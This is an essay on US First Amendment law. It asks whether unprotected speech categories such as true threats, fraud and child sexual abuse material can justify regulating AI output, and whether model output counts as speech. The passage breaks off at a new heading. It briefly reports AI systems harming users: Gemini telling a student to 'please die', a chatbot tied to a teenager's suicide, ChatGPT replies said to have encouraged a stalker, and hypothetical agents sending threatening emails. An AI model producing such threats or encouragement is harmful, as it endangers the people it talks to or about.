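# Unprotected Speech Categories (True Threats, Fraud, Child Sexual Abuse Material) as a Model for Regulating AI Content

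## What speech does the First Amendment leave unprotected, and who decides?

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds only federal, state and local government, so a company that deletes a customer's post does not violate it, as *First Amendment 101*, a guide from the American Civil Liberties Union, points out. Courts have never read the amendment's wording as absolute. Nobody has a constitutional right to threaten to kill a neighbor, or to trick a pensioner out of her savings with a lie. The US Supreme Court has placed a short list of such kinds of speech, called unprotected categories, outside the amendment. The government may punish speech in these categories for its content.

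Most of the cases on unprotected speech predate AI models, meaning here software that writes text or makes images on request. These models can produce a death threat, a fraudulent email or a sexual image of a child in seconds. Legislators who want to regulate the models, or the providers that develop and operate them, can argue that their rules cover only categories of speech the Constitution never protected. How much regulation that argument can justify depends on what the categories are and how the Court controls them.

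### How courts test a law about speech

Courts first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. The ACLU guide gives the example of a city that bans protests after 11 p.m. The rule is content-neutral if it covers all protests and content-based if it covers only political ones. If it covers only Republican protests, it also discriminates by viewpoint, which courts regard as worse.

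A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny. Courts presume that it is unconstitutional, and the government has to prove that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier remark that it is "rare" for such a law to be permissible. Content-neutral laws get intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Rational-basis review, the most lenient standard, requires only a legitimate aim and some logical connection between the aim and the law.

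A law that regulates only unprotected speech can avoid strict scrutiny. It might face rational-basis review or no First Amendment review at all, according to *The First Amendment* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing. Legislatures therefore have a strong reason to fit a statute within one of the unprotected categories, because governments usually lose under strict scrutiny and usually win under rational-basis review.

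### The list

The Congressional Research Service counts eight categories:

- Incitement is advocacy that a speaker directs at imminent lawless action and that is likely to produce it.
- True threats are serious expressions of an intent to commit unlawful violence against a person or group.
- Fighting words are insults likely to provoke the average person into hitting back.
- Obscenity is sexual material that, taken as a whole, appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.
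- Defamation is a false statement of fact that injures someone's reputation, made with the degree of fault that the law requires.
- Fraud is a knowing misrepresentation of an important fact, intended to mislead a listener who then relies on it or suffers by it.
- Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which older cases and statutes call "child pornography", is imagery that shows sexual conduct by real children.
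- Speech integral to criminal conduct is speech that does part of the work of a crime, such as soliciting a murder or agreeing to a robbery.

Lawyers' lists of unprotected speech differ. The ACLU's table includes harassment and omits fraud. *Unprotected Speech Synopsis*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech advocacy group, says there is no general exception for harassment or for hate speech, which many people wrongly believe is unprotected.

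The categories also differ in force. Some have narrowed, and a legislature can rely on them only in their present form. The Supreme Court still cites fighting words as an example, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has not upheld a government action on that ground since 1942. FIRE confines the category to face-to-face encounters that would provoke an immediate violent reaction, so text on a screen seems unlikely to qualify. Defamation has narrowed too, since a public official who sues must now prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth.

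### From weighing value to looking for a tradition

For most of American history, the First Amendment protected little speech, so its boundary hardly mattered. *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking*, an article in the *California Law Review*, recounts that governments could once restrict even political speech if a jury found that the speaker had bad intentions and threatened the public welfare. The Supreme Court became much more protective in the 1930s and 1940s. It then needed to explain which speech got the new protection, since people also use words to make contracts, fix prices and plan burglaries.

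In *Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a state statute that New Hampshire's courts had read to cover only face-to-face words likely to make the addressee fight. Oregon State University's open textbook *Speech and Expression* reproduces that reading. The Court reasoned that fighting words had such "slight social value as a step to truth" that society's interest in order and morality clearly outweighed any benefit from them. It also said that governments had always been able to punish a few well-defined classes of speech without raising a constitutional problem. The opinion therefore explained the exception by both the low value of the speech and the history of punishing it, and for decades nobody had to choose between the two explanations.

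The Supreme Court has both added to and removed from the list of unprotected speech categories. It extended First Amendment protection to blasphemy, which courts had for more than a century assumed was unprotected, and to commercial advertising. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it added child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the list.

The Supreme Court faced this choice in a case about dogfighting videos. Congress had made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain, with up to five years in prison. It was mainly targeting "crush videos", in which women torture small animals to death for the sexual gratification of viewers. But prosecutors used the law against Robert Stevens, who sold films of pit bulls fighting and hunting. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. On appeal, the government asked the justices to recognize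 depictions of animal cruelty as a new category of unprotected speech. It proposed that courts decide all such requests by weighing the value of the speech against its harm to society.

In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, by eight votes to one, to treat depictions of animal cruelty as a new category of unprotected speech. Chief Justice John Roberts called the government's proposed test, which weighed the value of speech against its social costs, "startling and dangerous". He wrote that the American people had already done that weighing when they adopted the First Amendment, and the government could not redo it whenever some speech seemed "not worth it". The *Chaplinsky* language about slight social value described the existing categories but did not authorize new ones. The government needed to show a historical tradition of leaving this kind of speech unprotected.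 It could show that Americans had banned cruelty to animals since a Massachusetts code of 1641, but not that they had a similar tradition of banning *depictions* of cruelty.

Under *Stevens*, an act's illegality does not make pictures or descriptions of it unprotected, which has consequences for AI. *Ferber* had seemed to be a counterexample, but Roberts treated CSAM as a special case of speech integral to crime, because the market for the images is closely tied to the abuse that produces them. He also acknowledged that there might be other categories that have always been unprotected but that no court has yet identified.

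A year later, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied the same approach to a new medium, video games. California had restricted the sale of extremely violent games to minors. The majority found no tradition of keeping depictions of violence from children, applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down. It did not accept the games' interactivity as a reason for a more lenient test. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Roberts, agreed only with the result, because he thought the law too vague. *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* observes that Roberts, who had written *Stevens* a year earlier, was now joining an opinion that accused the majority of misapplying it. Opponents of AI regulation still cite *Brown* first. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, calls it a "formidable bulwark" against weaker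 speech protection for new technologies.

*Chiles*, decided on March 31, 2026, shows that the current justices are still strict about exceptions to free speech protection. Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only conversation, challenged the law as it applied to her. Colorado argued that it was regulating medical treatment, which it considered conduct. The Court held, eight to one, that talk does not become conduct because a state calls it treatment. It also held that a state must find a specific tradition that fits its specific law, and so rejected Colorado's fallback argument, which combined several old traditions (licensing of doctors, informed-consent rules, malpractice suits) into one broad exception for substandard professional care.

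The Supreme Court decides which categories of speech are unprotected, and it gives little weight to a legislature's view that some speech is harmful or worthless. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, reads *Chiles* as a "direct warning" to states whose AI bills prohibit certain outputs or require certain statements. NetChoice has an interest in that reading, which goes further than the case does. Chiles is a person who was speaking to her own clients, and Colorado let her take one side of a question but not the other. A rule that stops a model from producing CSAM doesn't restrict what a person says to clients or favor one side of a question. But the Court's refusal to build a new exception from pieces of old ones does apply directly to any state that hopes to justify a general law on "harmful AI content" by pointing to fraud, threats and obscenity together.

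### Did courts ever follow the historical test?

Many scholars doubt the history. *United States v. Stevens*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment published in 2010, the year of the decision, criticized the new approach for making it harder for courts to account for social harms as circumstances change. *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* goes further and argues that the test misdescribes what judges had been doing. According to that paper, courts before 2010 mostly asked whether speech contributed to public debate. When it did not, they often let legislatures regulate it with little or no scrutiny, even if it belonged to no unprotected category.

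Stalking is the article's main evidence. Many stalkers never threaten anyone, and when they stalk by sending messages, the messages are usually the crime itself rather than "integral" to another offense. Stalking laws also lack a long tradition, since California passed the first one in 1990. Yet before *Stevens*, courts upheld most of these laws, as they had upheld earlier laws against abusive telephone calls. Since then, according to the article, judges have either struck such laws down or stretched the recognized categories to fit them, a practice it calls "categorical bloat".

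*Ferber* also fits poorly with the historical account. In its 1982 opinion, the Court discussed the harms and benefits of banning CSAM at length, which looked to many readers like the kind of balancing that Roberts later condemned. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), every justice agreed that a content-based rule of trademark law did not need heightened scrutiny, but only three based that conclusion on historical tradition alone.

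The objection seems largely right about the history but has been less accurate as a prediction. In *Chiles*, eight justices again described the exceptions as few, narrow and historical. Anyone drafting an AI statute today has to assume that the list is close to fixed, and should expect the main arguments to be about how far an existing category extends.

### Limits inside a category

Even a statute confined to unprotected speech can violate the First Amendment. In 1990 several teenagers in St. Paul, Minnesota, allegedly burned a cross inside the fenced yard of a Black family. The city charged one of them under an ordinance against symbols that arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court had interpreted the ordinance to reach only fighting words, and the city concluded that the ordinance was constitutional.

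The U.S. Supreme Court struck down St. Paul's ordinance in *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the unprotected categories are not "entirely invisible to the Constitution". The government may regulate such speech because of the feature that makes it unprotected, but not to suppress ideas. For example, it may ban libel, but it may not ban only libel that criticizes the government. St. Paul had banned fighting words only on the subjects it listed, and in practice the rule would have let one side of an argument about race use fighting words while forbidding the other side to use them.

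Lawmakers may sometimes restrict only part of an unprotected category. Scalia's example in *R.A.V.* was threats against the president. Threats are unprotected because they cause fear and disruption and because the speaker may carry them out. Those reasons apply with special force to the president, so Congress may single out threats against him. But it may not criminalize only the threats against him that mention his policy on aid to inner cities, because that policy has nothing to do with why threats are unprotected.

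*R.A.V.* also permits a state to prohibit obscenity in some media or markets but not others, which helps legislatures that want AI-specific rules. On that reasoning, a ban on AI-generated obscenity does not discriminate by content merely because it does not cover magazines. A ban that covered only AI-generated libel of sitting officials would be much harder to defend, because it comes close to Scalia's example of what a government may not do.

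### Laws that reach too far

In *Stevens*, the Court struck down the animal-cruelty statute because it was overbroad. A law is overbroad if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the speech it may lawfully punish, so a court must first work out what the law covers. This statute covered any depiction of an animal being intentionally wounded or killed, if the act was illegal where someone made, sold or possessed the depiction. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so a shop there could commit a crime by selling a magazine that showed a lawful deer hunt in another state. The Court cited estimates of $135 million a year in sales for hunting magazines alone, against about $1 million for crush videos.

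The statute's exception for work with "serious" value did not save it, because the First Amendment also protects speech without serious value, which is most of what people say to one another. The government promised to prosecute only extreme cruelty, but Roberts replied that the Court would not uphold an unconstitutional law merely because officials promised to use it responsibly. He expressly left undecided whether Congress could ban crush videos in a narrower statute.

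Stevens had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all or most of its uses. Outside free-speech cases, such a challenge is very hard to win because, under one common test, the challenger must show that the law would not be valid under any circumstances. The First Amendment allows an easier route, called overbreadth, which lets a person whose own speech might be punishable have the entire law struck down because of its effect on other people.

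Chiles brought an as-applied challenge. She accepted that Colorado could forbid physical techniques such as electric shocks and objected only to applying the law to her conversations, so her victory left the rest of the statute standing. The type of challenge matters a good deal for AI laws because many of them will have some valid uses and some doubtful ones. A provider that wins a facial challenge frees the whole industry from the statute, while an as-applied win may protect only that provider's product.

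Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a message telling his former wife that he will kill her, and he sends it. A law that punishes him raises no new constitutional question. A prosecutor must prove what he sent and the state of mind the law requires, and a court decides afterward whether the message was a true threat. Now suppose a state instead requires the provider to make its model unable to write such a message. When the model produces the words, nobody has threatened anyone. The user may be writing a crime novel or preparing an exercise for police dispatchers, and the rule would stop those users as well as the man who means it. The true-threats category plainly supports the first law, but legislators and AI companies disagree about whether it gives the state any authority to pass the second.

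## Is the output of an AI model speech at all?

When a chatbot writes a death threat for a user, it isn't obvious that the First Amendment covers the words. Lawyers call this the question of coverage and distinguish it from the question of protection. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, drew that distinction in a 2026 case about computer files for printing guns. The government has to justify a restriction in First Amendment terms only if the First Amendment covers the restricted activity, and even then the person challenging the restriction may still lose in court.

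How much the unprotected categories matter to AI law depends on whether the First Amendment covers a model's outputs. If it doesn't, a state with any reasonable purpose may forbid a model to write threats, jokes or tax advice, whether or not they fit an unprotected category. If it does, a ban on particular content must fit a category or survive strict scrutiny, so most of what the state may ban falls within the categories.

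Most writers on both sides accept that a model has no constitutional rights of its own. They disagree about whether a rule on its outputs burdens any person's rights.

### The provider, the user and the listener

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) named three parties whose free speech rights might protect a model's output: the company that makes the model, the user who speaks with its help, and the user who reads what it writes.

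An AI company's claim that its model's output is its own speech rests on a comparison with newspapers. A publisher shapes articles it doesn't write by hiring reporters and setting policies, and an AI company shapes answers by selecting training data and using human ratings to encourage some answers and discourage others. Corporations have speech rights, so the answers may count as the company's speech. But Volokh and colleagues point out that companies make many decisions that affect what they say, including whom to hire, and the First Amendment can't protect all of them. They also note that nobody at the company has written or even seen most of the outputs. The legal scholar Dan Burk, whom they cite, compares such text to patterns in clouds, in which people find a meaning that nobody put there. Volokh and colleagues conclude that the company's claim is hard to judge, and that courts may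 never need to judge it.

Users have a claim as speakers because they draft and edit with these models. Several federal appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers in public, since the footage lets people speak about what they saw. On this view, a model deserves the same protection as a camera, though neither expresses anything itself.

Volokh and colleagues rely mainly on the rights of listeners. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to notify the post office if they wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad. The sender was a foreign government, which may have had no First Amendment rights, and the Court relied on the recipient's rights. Dead authors have no rights either, yet a state could hardly ban Aristotle's works. If a state barred models from criticizing the government, readers would lose arguments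 that might have changed their votes, regardless of who or what wrote them.

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, restated the case, again putting the reader first and the company second. He wrote it at TechFreedom, a think tank, and has since joined NetChoice. He mainly adds a warning that if outputs were not speech, officials could make a model refuse to discuss immigration enforcement or Gaza, or require it to condemn diversity programs. At a panel that the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) held in September, he also compared models to a newspaper's ink and paper, which a state may not tax to target the newspaper.

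Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel that some of a developer's choices are expressive and "a lot of them are not". That seems more accurate than treating everything a provider does as editing. Deciding how firmly a model should contradict its user resembles an editor's decision, but deciding how long to store chat logs does not.

### Salib's answer

Salib (2024) makes the fullest argument against this view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with catastrophic risks. He argues that courts must ask whose speech an output is, and that no one with First Amendment rights communicates through it.

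Salib first argues that a chatbot's output is not its provider's speech. The designer of *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border guard in a totalitarian state, built the game to say something about tyranny. The makers of a general chatbot instead want a system that can say nearly anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which its engineers probably had nothing to say. In Salib's view, training a model to be polite or harmless doesn't make its output the provider's speech, just as raising a child to be kind doesn't make the child's remarks the mother's. If the child says she loves an aunt whom her mother can't stand, she isn't expressing her mother's opinion.

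This argument works well for rootworms but less well where a company has decided what its model should say about a disputed subject and has trained or instructed the model accordingly. Salib replies that such methods instill broad values and can't reliably convey a chosen message. But how much control a company has is a question of fact, and it may differ between two outputs of the same model.

Salib argues that a rule about what a model may generate doesn't regulate the user's speech, because it takes effect before the user has adopted the output as her own. His example is a woman who asks a friend for a haiku about fettuccine. The friend wrote the poem, so it is the friend's speech. If the woman then walks down the street chanting it, she has adopted the words and the chant is her speech. Bans on filming are a problem for this argument, because they also take effect before the person with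 the camera has said anything, and courts still treat them as a burden on speech.

In reply, Salib accepts that an output can be a useful tool for a speaker, like a loudspeaker, and that a law restricting such tools should face intermediate scrutiny. (Minnesota argues that an image generator is a tool and not speech.) Where a person merely wants to read the output, Salib would require the government to have a legitimate and genuine reason for the restriction. His rule therefore gives AI outputs some First Amendment protection, and much of his disagreement with Volokh and colleagues is about how strictly courts should review the law.

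The difference still matters a great deal for legislation. Developers can't control outputs precisely, and a model trained to refuse one request may answer a disguised version of it. Salib argues that an effective safety law therefore has to cover more than the outputs it aims to prevent. To keep a model from explaining how to make the nerve agent VX, a regulator may have to penalize help with tear gas or rat poison too. A court applying strict scrutiny could strike down that extra coverage as broader than necessary, whereas a court using his more lenient tests would probably uphold it.

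Other writers go further and argue that AI output is not speech at all. Branum (2026) summarizes two such arguments in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?* Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that there is no speech because no human speaker knows what the model will produce as it produces it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that there is none because models lack communicative intent. The argument from intent has a technical precursor in a 2021 article, recounted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (2026), that described language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch word sequences together by probability, without reference to meaning.

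If speech requires a speaker who means something, the argument from intent is hard to rebut as applied to the model. It is less relevant to the people who build and use it. Companies design these systems to produce text that people will understand, and a voter can learn something from an answer whether or not the model meant anything. Salib himself doesn't rely on the parrot description. He points out that models solve problems absent from their training data, and he thinks courts can treat outputs like speech without settling what happens inside the model.

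### A test from copyright law

A 2026 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University seeks a middle position on whether AI output is speech. It begins with Stephen Thaler, who tried to register the copyright in an AI-generated picture with his machine listed as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed that only humans can be authors. The essay proposes that courts screen free speech claims using two factors from the Copyright Office's approach: how much a human contributed to the expression, and how predictably the output followed from that contribution.

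A journalist who drafts an opinion piece and has a model tighten the prose would pass the test. An artist who generates hundreds of images and arranges a few of them would get protection only for the selection and arrangement. A campaign operative would fail if she told a swarm of AI agents to promote a candidate and let them write thousands of messages. Someone who can show drafts or chat logs would be presumed covered, while material produced faster than any human could review it would be presumed not covered.

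Copyright seems an awkward model for deciding whether AI output is speech. If the Copyright Office refuses to register a picture, nobody owns it and everyone may still view and share it, but if a court denies the picture First Amendment coverage, the government may ban it. The same threshold could therefore harm the public much more in First Amendment law than it does in copyright law.

Branum, who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that nobody could administer such a rule across the internet. Readers can seldom tell from a text who wrote it. OpenAI withdrew its AI text detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy, and detectors disproportionately misclassify the writing of non-native English speakers. Platforms would probably fall back on checking whether a real person holds the account, although a verified person can post text that a model wrote.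 People who want to speak anonymously would then have to identify themselves to someone first. But Branum accepts that the difficulty doesn't arise when a law regulates a chatbot provider, because the source of the text is already clear. Her objection is strongest against rules for social media and weaker against the rules on providers that legislators most often propose.

Mwafulirwa (2026), in *A Free Speech Dilemma*, would draw the boundary case by case, using evidence such as the share of training data that humans wrote and how much prompts shape the results. Today's chatbots would be protected because they still have a human link, but a later system trained mostly on machine-made text might not be. It is hard to see why the share of human-written training data should matter to a reader who wants an answer.

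### Can anyone have a right to hear what nobody said?

The listener's claim avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require finding an author, but it depends on how courts read a few old cases.

Salib accepts that Americans have a right to listen to people who have no First Amendment rights, but he thinks that right is weak. His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak, and the government refused him entry under a statute aimed at advocates of communism. The Supreme Court acknowledged the professors' interest in hearing him but ruled for the government without applying strict scrutiny. Two years later, in *Pell v. Procunier*, the Court let California deny journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. In both cases the speaker lacked the relevant right, so only the listener's interest remained, and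 the government won easily.

The two cases, however, arose at the border and in a prison, where judges defer to officials anyway. Salib answers the point about the border with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court protected a foreign union organizer from deportation for what he had said. That was also an immigration case, so Salib infers that Bridges won because he had speech rights of his own. But Bridges already lived in the United States, while Mandel was asking to come in, and American law has long given the government more latitude over entry. Comparing the two cases therefore can't show that their outcomes differed because Mandel's listeners lacked a protected speaker.

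*Lamont* supports the opposite view, since the listener won even though the sender was a foreign government. Salib reads it as a privacy case because the law made people identify themselves as readers of communist literature. The law did impose that burden, but the Court rested its decision on the addressee's First Amendment rights, which fits Volokh and colleagues' reading better.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay raises a different objection, that all the right-to-listen cases involved humans speaking to other humans. A person may enjoy whale song without having a constitutional right to hear it, and at least one court has refused to recognize a right to listen to captive macaques. The essay also cites *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court turned away listeners who could not tie their complaint to specific speakers and specific suppressed content.

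*Murthy* limits who may sue, but a provider facing a penalty under a statute can sue on its own account, so the case is a smaller obstacle than it looks. The comparison of chatbots to macaques is also weak, because a macaque's calls contain no argument about abortion or taxes. But the objection is right that none of the Supreme Court's cases involved words that no human composed, since Aristotle was a person and foreign governments consist of people.

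If free speech exists so that citizens can inform themselves and judge their government, a ban on AI criticism of the governor harms them as much as a ban on foreign pamphlets would. Listeners therefore probably keep their right even when there is no speaker, at least for political and factual material. It is much less certain that restrictions on that right would face strict scrutiny. Salib's alternative gives readers little protection, since the statute that the Court let stand in *Mandel* targeted a particular political doctrine.

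### What courts have decided so far

The Supreme Court came closest to addressing this question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted the power of large social media companies to remove or demote users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards. But the Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of the laws' applications, as a facial challenge requires.

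In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that an algorithm that removes posts supporting a certain candidate carries out a choice that humans made. She was less sure about platform owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove whatever is hateful. She asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a language model decides what counts as hateful, but she did not answer the question. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the outcome, also asked whether decisions by AI algorithms are as expressive as human ones.

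*Moody* helps a provider most when a law would force it to abandon a content policy that its staff wrote, and less when a law forbids an answer that nobody at the company chose or foresaw.

A federal trial court in Florida faced the issue directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued Character Technologies and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

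In May 2025, Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor assert the rights of young male customers. But she also required the company to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and found that it had not. Its lawyers had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how it was similar. Citing Barrett's opinion, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage", and she let most of the claims go forward.

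Conway thus left open whether the First Amendment covers AI output. She was ruling on a motion at the start of a lawsuit, and her decision binds no other court. Goldman criticized the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that words strung together are speech by definition, so a court could sensibly ask only who was speaking. He also noted that Barrett's concurrence isn't law. The company had relied on listeners' rights and avoided claiming to be the publisher, which preserved its options in defamation suits but, in Goldman's view, gave up some of its best arguments. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged early review, arguing that the first decisions about a new medium can become defaults for decades. Branum reports that the parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could rule on the merits.

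Later chatbot cases have added little. On April 13, 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and concerned one man's access, so it is weak evidence about whether outputs in general are speech. The same day, a federal judge let a family's suit over a murder-suicide continue, but the argument he rejected concerned a parallel case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In July, Columbia Journalism Review reported that courts had still given no definitive guidance, with OpenAI raising a speech defense in a suit over a university shooting. A state defending an AI law today can argue that outputs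 aren't speech, but it would be wise to have a second argument ready.

The *Defense Distributed* decision of February 2026 gives states firmer support for regulating one kind of output, computer code. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed people digital files that could program a 3D printer to make a gun. The Third Circuit rejected the argument by Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, that all code is speech. It compared purely functional code to a car engine, which a mechanic can build without expressing anything. But it recognized that code can also carry ideas between people, and discussed a 1999 case in which cryptographers had used source code to state hypotheses and review one another's work. The court concluded that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted by the gun-rights news site Bearing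 Arms, 2026). The company's complaint failed because it had not described any expressive use.

Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when the code shows further signs of expressiveness. In *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, Bloomberg Law (2026) argued that the ruling against the company had improved technology companies' chances of claiming protection for code, if judges find the code expressive enough.

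For AI, much then depends on what an output is for. An essay or a threatening letter is written for people to read, so the comparison with an engine doesn't fit. Commands that an AI agent sends to an airline's booking system are much more like an engine. Malicious code falls in between, because a criminal may run it and a security researcher may publish it to explain a flaw. A state that bans models from producing working malware can therefore cite *Defense Distributed*, though the researcher will probably cite the cryptographers' cases in response. The decision offers much less help to a state that wants to stop a chatbot from writing threats.

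## Whose intent counts when a chatbot writes a threat, a libel or criminal advice?

Even if the First Amendment covers a model's output, a state may punish output that falls in an unprotected category. Most of those categories depend partly on mens rea, the mental state the law requires for liability. A person acts purposely if he wants a result and knowingly if he is practically certain of it. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he should have noticed the risk but didn't. Courts have no settled way to attribute any of these states to a language model, so a prosecutor or plaintiff has to look for the required mental state in the user or in people at the provider.

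The model's lack of intent helps a state argue that outputs aren't speech. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, made this argument in *Garcia*. If it fails, the state has to fit the output within a category of unprotected speech, and the lack of intent makes that harder.

### What a prosecutor has to prove about a threat

The Supreme Court defined true threats in *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about cross burning. The speaker must mean to communicate a serious intent to commit violence, but he need not plan to carry it out, because a bluff can also frighten the victim. Barry Black had led a Ku Klux Klan rally where a cross was burned on private land with the owner's consent. In a separate incident, two men had tried to burn a cross in a Black neighbor's yard. The Court held that Virginia could make it a crime to burn a cross with intent to intimidate. But the state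 also let jurors infer that intent from the burning alone. That made Black's conviction invalid, because Klan members also burn crosses at rallies to express their ideology to one another.

*Black* left lower courts unsure what a speaker must know about the effect of his words. The Court answered in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician who never replied. Whenever she blocked him, he opened a new account. One message read "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you", and another told her to die. Whalen stopped walking alone and canceled concerts. A jury convicted Counterman of stalking, and he received a four-and-a-half-year sentence (Howe, *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute*). Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the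 messages threatening.

The Supreme Court threw out the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, not on its author's state of mind. But the state may punish the author only if he was at least reckless, meaning that he knew others could take his words as threatening violence and sent them anyway. Kagan required this to limit the chilling effect, in which people who fear misjudging the line, or paying for a lawyer, also keep quiet about things that aren't threats.

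MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Counterman v. Colorado* recounts how Kagan compared this rule with those for other categories. Public figures who sue for libel must likewise prove knowledge or recklessness. A distributor of obscenity must know the character of the material. Incitement requires that the speaker intend disorder, not just that disorder be likely. Justice Amy Coney Barrett answered in dissent that intent matters less than this comparison suggests. She noted that a private person can recover actual damages for libel by meeting an objective standard, and that the government may stop misleading advertising regardless of what the advertiser knew. Her examples are useful to anyone who wants to hold an AI company liable without proving what its staff were thinking.

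*Counterman* was also an odd case for settling the law of threats. The jury never had to find that Counterman threatened anyone, as *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* points out. Prosecutors had dropped the threat charge before trial, and the jury convicted him under a provision about repeated communications that cause serious emotional distress. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted this in her opinion. She thought that repeated unwanted contact leaves much less room for innocent misunderstanding than a single remark does. By her reasoning, a man who tells an AI agent to keep writing to a woman who has blocked him fits a stalking law better than a threats law. He does wrong by deciding to continue, and the state wouldn't need to show that he knew about any particular sentence the agent wrote.

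### A user's threat, a model's threat and a known defect

A user who asks a chatbot for a death threat and sends it has clearly communicated a threat under the law. It makes no difference that software chose the words, just as it would make none if he had copied them from a film. His prompts may make the case easier to prove, because they record what he wanted. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh announced charges against a man they accused of stalking and threatening more than ten women. They alleged that he had used ChatGPT as a confidant and that its replies had encouraged him, but they charged only the man, under ordinary stalking and threat statutes.

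The user's liability is less certain if he never reads the message. Suppose a landlord tells an AI agent to collect overdue rent, and it emails a tenant that someone will break his legs. Any reasonable person would call the email a threat. But the landlord was probably negligent at most, and after *Counterman* negligence isn't enough for a conviction. If he had seen the agent do the same thing the week before, he would have consciously taken the risk.

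A model might also threaten its own user unprompted. In 2024 Google's Gemini told a Michigan graduate student who wanted help with homework that he was a waste of resources and should "please die". The message was cruel but probably not a true threat, because it expressed no intent to harm him. Even a chatbot's statement that it will kill its user might fail the objective test, because most readers know that it can't physically attack anyone. The answer could change if the model has access to the user's door locks or can hire people online. A threat to publish the user's private photographs would not be a threat of violence, though a person who made it might be guilty of extortion.

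Even if the words do amount to a threat, it is hard to identify anyone who has committed a crime, because the model isn't a legal person and no employee knew of the message. It is also unclear whether the First Amendment protects the message. On one reading of *Counterman*, the message is unprotected because of what it conveys, and the recklessness rule exists only so that human speakers don't censor themselves. A state could argue that the rule shouldn't apply to a model, which doesn't fear prosecution. But the provider does respond to legal risk, and it would probably make its model refuse anything resembling a threat. The chilling effect would then fall on users such as novelists and police trainers, who would lose lawful text.

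A provider that knows about the problem is in a weaker position. Suppose the safety team at a companion-chatbot company has read fifty complaints about threats of violence, and the company leaves the product as it is. That is reckless in the ordinary sense of the word. The company could reply that *Counterman* concerns a speaker's awareness of his own statements, while its staff can't know what the model will write next. That reply seems less persuasive the more specific the danger is. A man who sets a machine to mail letters at random from a pile that he knows contains death threats can hardly excuse himself by saying he didn't know which letter would go out.

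Every provider knows that a model with millions of users will eventually produce something terrible. That general knowledge can't be enough to prove recklessness, or every provider would be reckless. A court would have to ask how often the model produced threats and how hard they would have been to prevent. It would also have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that its own files would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove knowing falsehood, because the plaintiff had to show the state of mind of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement. By analogy, a threat stored in a server log would be weak evidence of the company's knowledge unless somebody with authority over the product had read it.

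### When advice becomes part of a crime

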